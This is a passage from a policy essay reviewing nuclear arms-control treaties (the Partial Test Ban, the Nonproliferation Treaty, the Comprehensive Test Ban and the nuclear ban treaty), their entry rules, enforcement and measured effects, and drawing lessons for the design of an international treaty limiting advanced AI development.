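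American officials had hoped that the treaty would also hold China back. They expected it to increase international pressure on Beijing, and they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China kept developing a bomb. Khrushchev did not respond to hints about this. But he wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would stand alone, according to a telegram from the American negotiator Averell Harriman in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Americans considered rewarding France rather than pressuring it, and a State Department list of documents from July 1963 includes a proposed offer of nuclear assistance to President de Gaulle. Neither approach worked, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

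France had not joined the treaty, and the Pentagon secretly collected data from French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. State Department officials warned that this might amount to taking part in the tests, which the treaty forbade, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them. Members of an AI treaty could likewise be tempted to learn from a forbidden project run by an ally outside the treaty.

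The superpowers also overlooked some of each other's violations. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty prohibited. Washington and Moscow complained to each other in private but tacitly agreed not to publicise the leaks, because publicity might have increased opposition to all testing. This preserved the treaty but left it loosely enforced. Violations would be harder to keep quiet if several rivals could detect them and one stood to gain by exposing them.

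### Two rivals limit everyone else

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States worried most about China, and the Soviet Union about West Germany, but both preferred that no other country get the bomb. This shared interest led to the Nonproliferation Treaty.

The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Many countries thought this unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

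France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The treaty took effect without them in 1970 because it required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries.

Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and let inspectors check that none has gone missing. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. A contributor to Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* thinks the protocol has made inspections more effective.

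More than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has left. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs without ever joining, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared.

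Most countries gave up little by joining, since they had no weapons programme. Some that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection instead. Because so many complied voluntarily, the leading powers could concentrate their threats and sanctions on a few difficult cases.

This worked best when the leading powers cooperated. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that sanctions hurt more when all of these powers take part. Russia and China once supported UN sanctions on North Korea and helped negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but both now resist such pressure. A state that wants nuclear weapons may need only one powerful protector, so a third leading power gives it another chance of finding one.

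The treaty's five-yearly review failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran alone. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing disputes over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

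Iran also shows how close a member can come to having a bomb. It has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent. According to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and by October its parliament was preparing to consider leaving the treaty, which a member can do with only three months' notice. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it let members hold large stocks of chips and leave at short notice.

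### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty have sought nuclear weapons less often than outsiders, but this does not prove that the treaty restrained them. Suppose that 80 countries never want nuclear weapons, while 20 others each have a 5 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year, whether or not they join. If all 80 join, along with 10 of the 20, an average of about 0.6 per cent of members will start a programme each year, compared with 5 per cent of outsiders, even though the treaty has had no effect.

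Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, try to correct for this. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its other characteristics, and they matched members with similar non-members. From the matched observations, they estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with 11 per cent of members.

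CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that matching can solve the problem. Two countries may look alike in the data even though only one wants a bomb, because a government that wants one has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a study's findings, because few countries have built nuclear weapons and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

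Hidden intentions probably make the treaty look more effective than it was. But comparing members with outsiders can miss part of its effect, because a country outside the treaty has less reason to build a bomb if its neighbours have promised not to. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the nearly sixfold gap doesn't reliably measure by how much.

### Forty-four vetoes

In the 1990s the nuclear powers returned to the idea of banning underground tests too. They negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member could block a decision. India blocked the text in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote the next month, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. But the treaty could not take effect until 44 named states had ratified it, so any one of them could still stop it.

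The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, these states were the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power stations or research reactors. The rule ensures that none of them is bound while another state on the list remains free to test, but it also lets any one of them stop the treaty from taking effect.

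By late 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify before it can take effect, according to Kommersant. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

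Even if each of the 44 had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only 10 per cent. A rule that required any 40 of them would succeed 93 per cent of the time. In practice the decisions are linked, because one refusal can give several other states an excuse. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia cited America's failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An older commentary from the same organisation criticises China and India for waiting for the United States.

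Testing has nearly stopped anyway. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only states on the list that never signed, carried out all of the confirmed ones. (President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny.)

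The established nuclear powers had already learned much from testing, so they gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would have. They also know that a new test could lead their rivals to test too. In November 2026 a Russian diplomat said that Russia would respond if the United States or any other state tested, according to Report.az. Yet the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not lead the United States, Russia or China to resume testing, presumably because those tests posed little threat to the three larger arsenals.

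The treaty's monitoring network already operates despite the missing ratifications. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told Kommersant that more than 90 per cent of the network's 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. Russia still sends data from the 32 on its territory. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, so nobody can use them to settle the American accusations. Governments can also abandon their restraint more easily than they could leave a treaty in force. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

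Other treaties had easier entry rules:

| Treaty | Who had to ratify it | Took effect | Nuclear powers outside when it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 1963 | France |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | 1970 | France and China |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states | Not yet | |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 2021 | All nine |

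The last of these treaties bans nuclear weapons completely. TRT World's *Treaty banning nuclear arms to enter into force in January* reports that campaigners hoped it would stigmatise the weapons even in countries that refused to sign. No single state could block the treaty, but it took effect without any of the states whose weapons it was meant to eliminate. The rule for when a treaty takes effect can therefore require too few of the important states as well as too many.

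### What an AI treaty could borrow

An AI treaty could take effect once the United States and China had both ratified it and its members held, for example, 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. The two countries have about 82 per cent between them, so other members would need to hold at least another 8. A third AI power with 2 per cent could not block the treaty alone. If the treaty also depended on a chip maker's records or factories, it would have to require ratification by the chip maker's state, which would give that state a veto too.

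A treaty's threshold for taking effect can accidentally give one country a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36 per cent, refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by lowering its threshold if too few states had joined after a year or two. Signatories could also build its monitoring system without waiting for it to take effect, as they did with the Comprehensive Test Ban.

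The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they worked together on the Nonproliferation Treaty to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Similarly, the United States and China might both prefer that no third state become an AI power, and together they could restrict chips, distillation and the release of open-weight models. But Chinese companies release the best open-weight models, so China would have to give up a source of influence that the Soviet Union never had with nuclear weapons.

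States that agreed not to build advanced AI would expect something in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel so that countries have less need for their own uranium enrichment equipment, which can also make material for bombs. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee its members computing time in monitored data centres instead of giving them chips they could use for forbidden projects. But members might not trust a guarantee that depended on one government after seeing the United States restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. A reserve of computing time run by an international body would be more convincing.

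A serious objection to using the Nonproliferation Treaty as a model is that it left the leaders' own arsenals in place. The United States and the Soviet Union could support it while continuing to build weapons, and *Is the NPT unraveling?* notes that the promise of disarmament has produced relatively little progress. A limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence would bind the United States and China first, while most other countries would give up only something they could not yet do. If the two leaders exempted themselves, the treaty might prevent a third AI power from emerging, but it would not stop the race between the two of them, which is the most dangerous one.

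Binding the leaders would make the bargain fairer, since the same cap on development would apply to everyone. Argentina's complaint would lose much of its force, although the leaders might still have more chips and, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, special voting rights. The leaders would also have a different reason to keep others out. In 1968 the superpowers were protecting an advantage they could keep increasing. Two AI powers that had stopped advancing could be overtaken, so they would have a stronger reason to hold back a third state, but a smaller lead to protect them if they failed.
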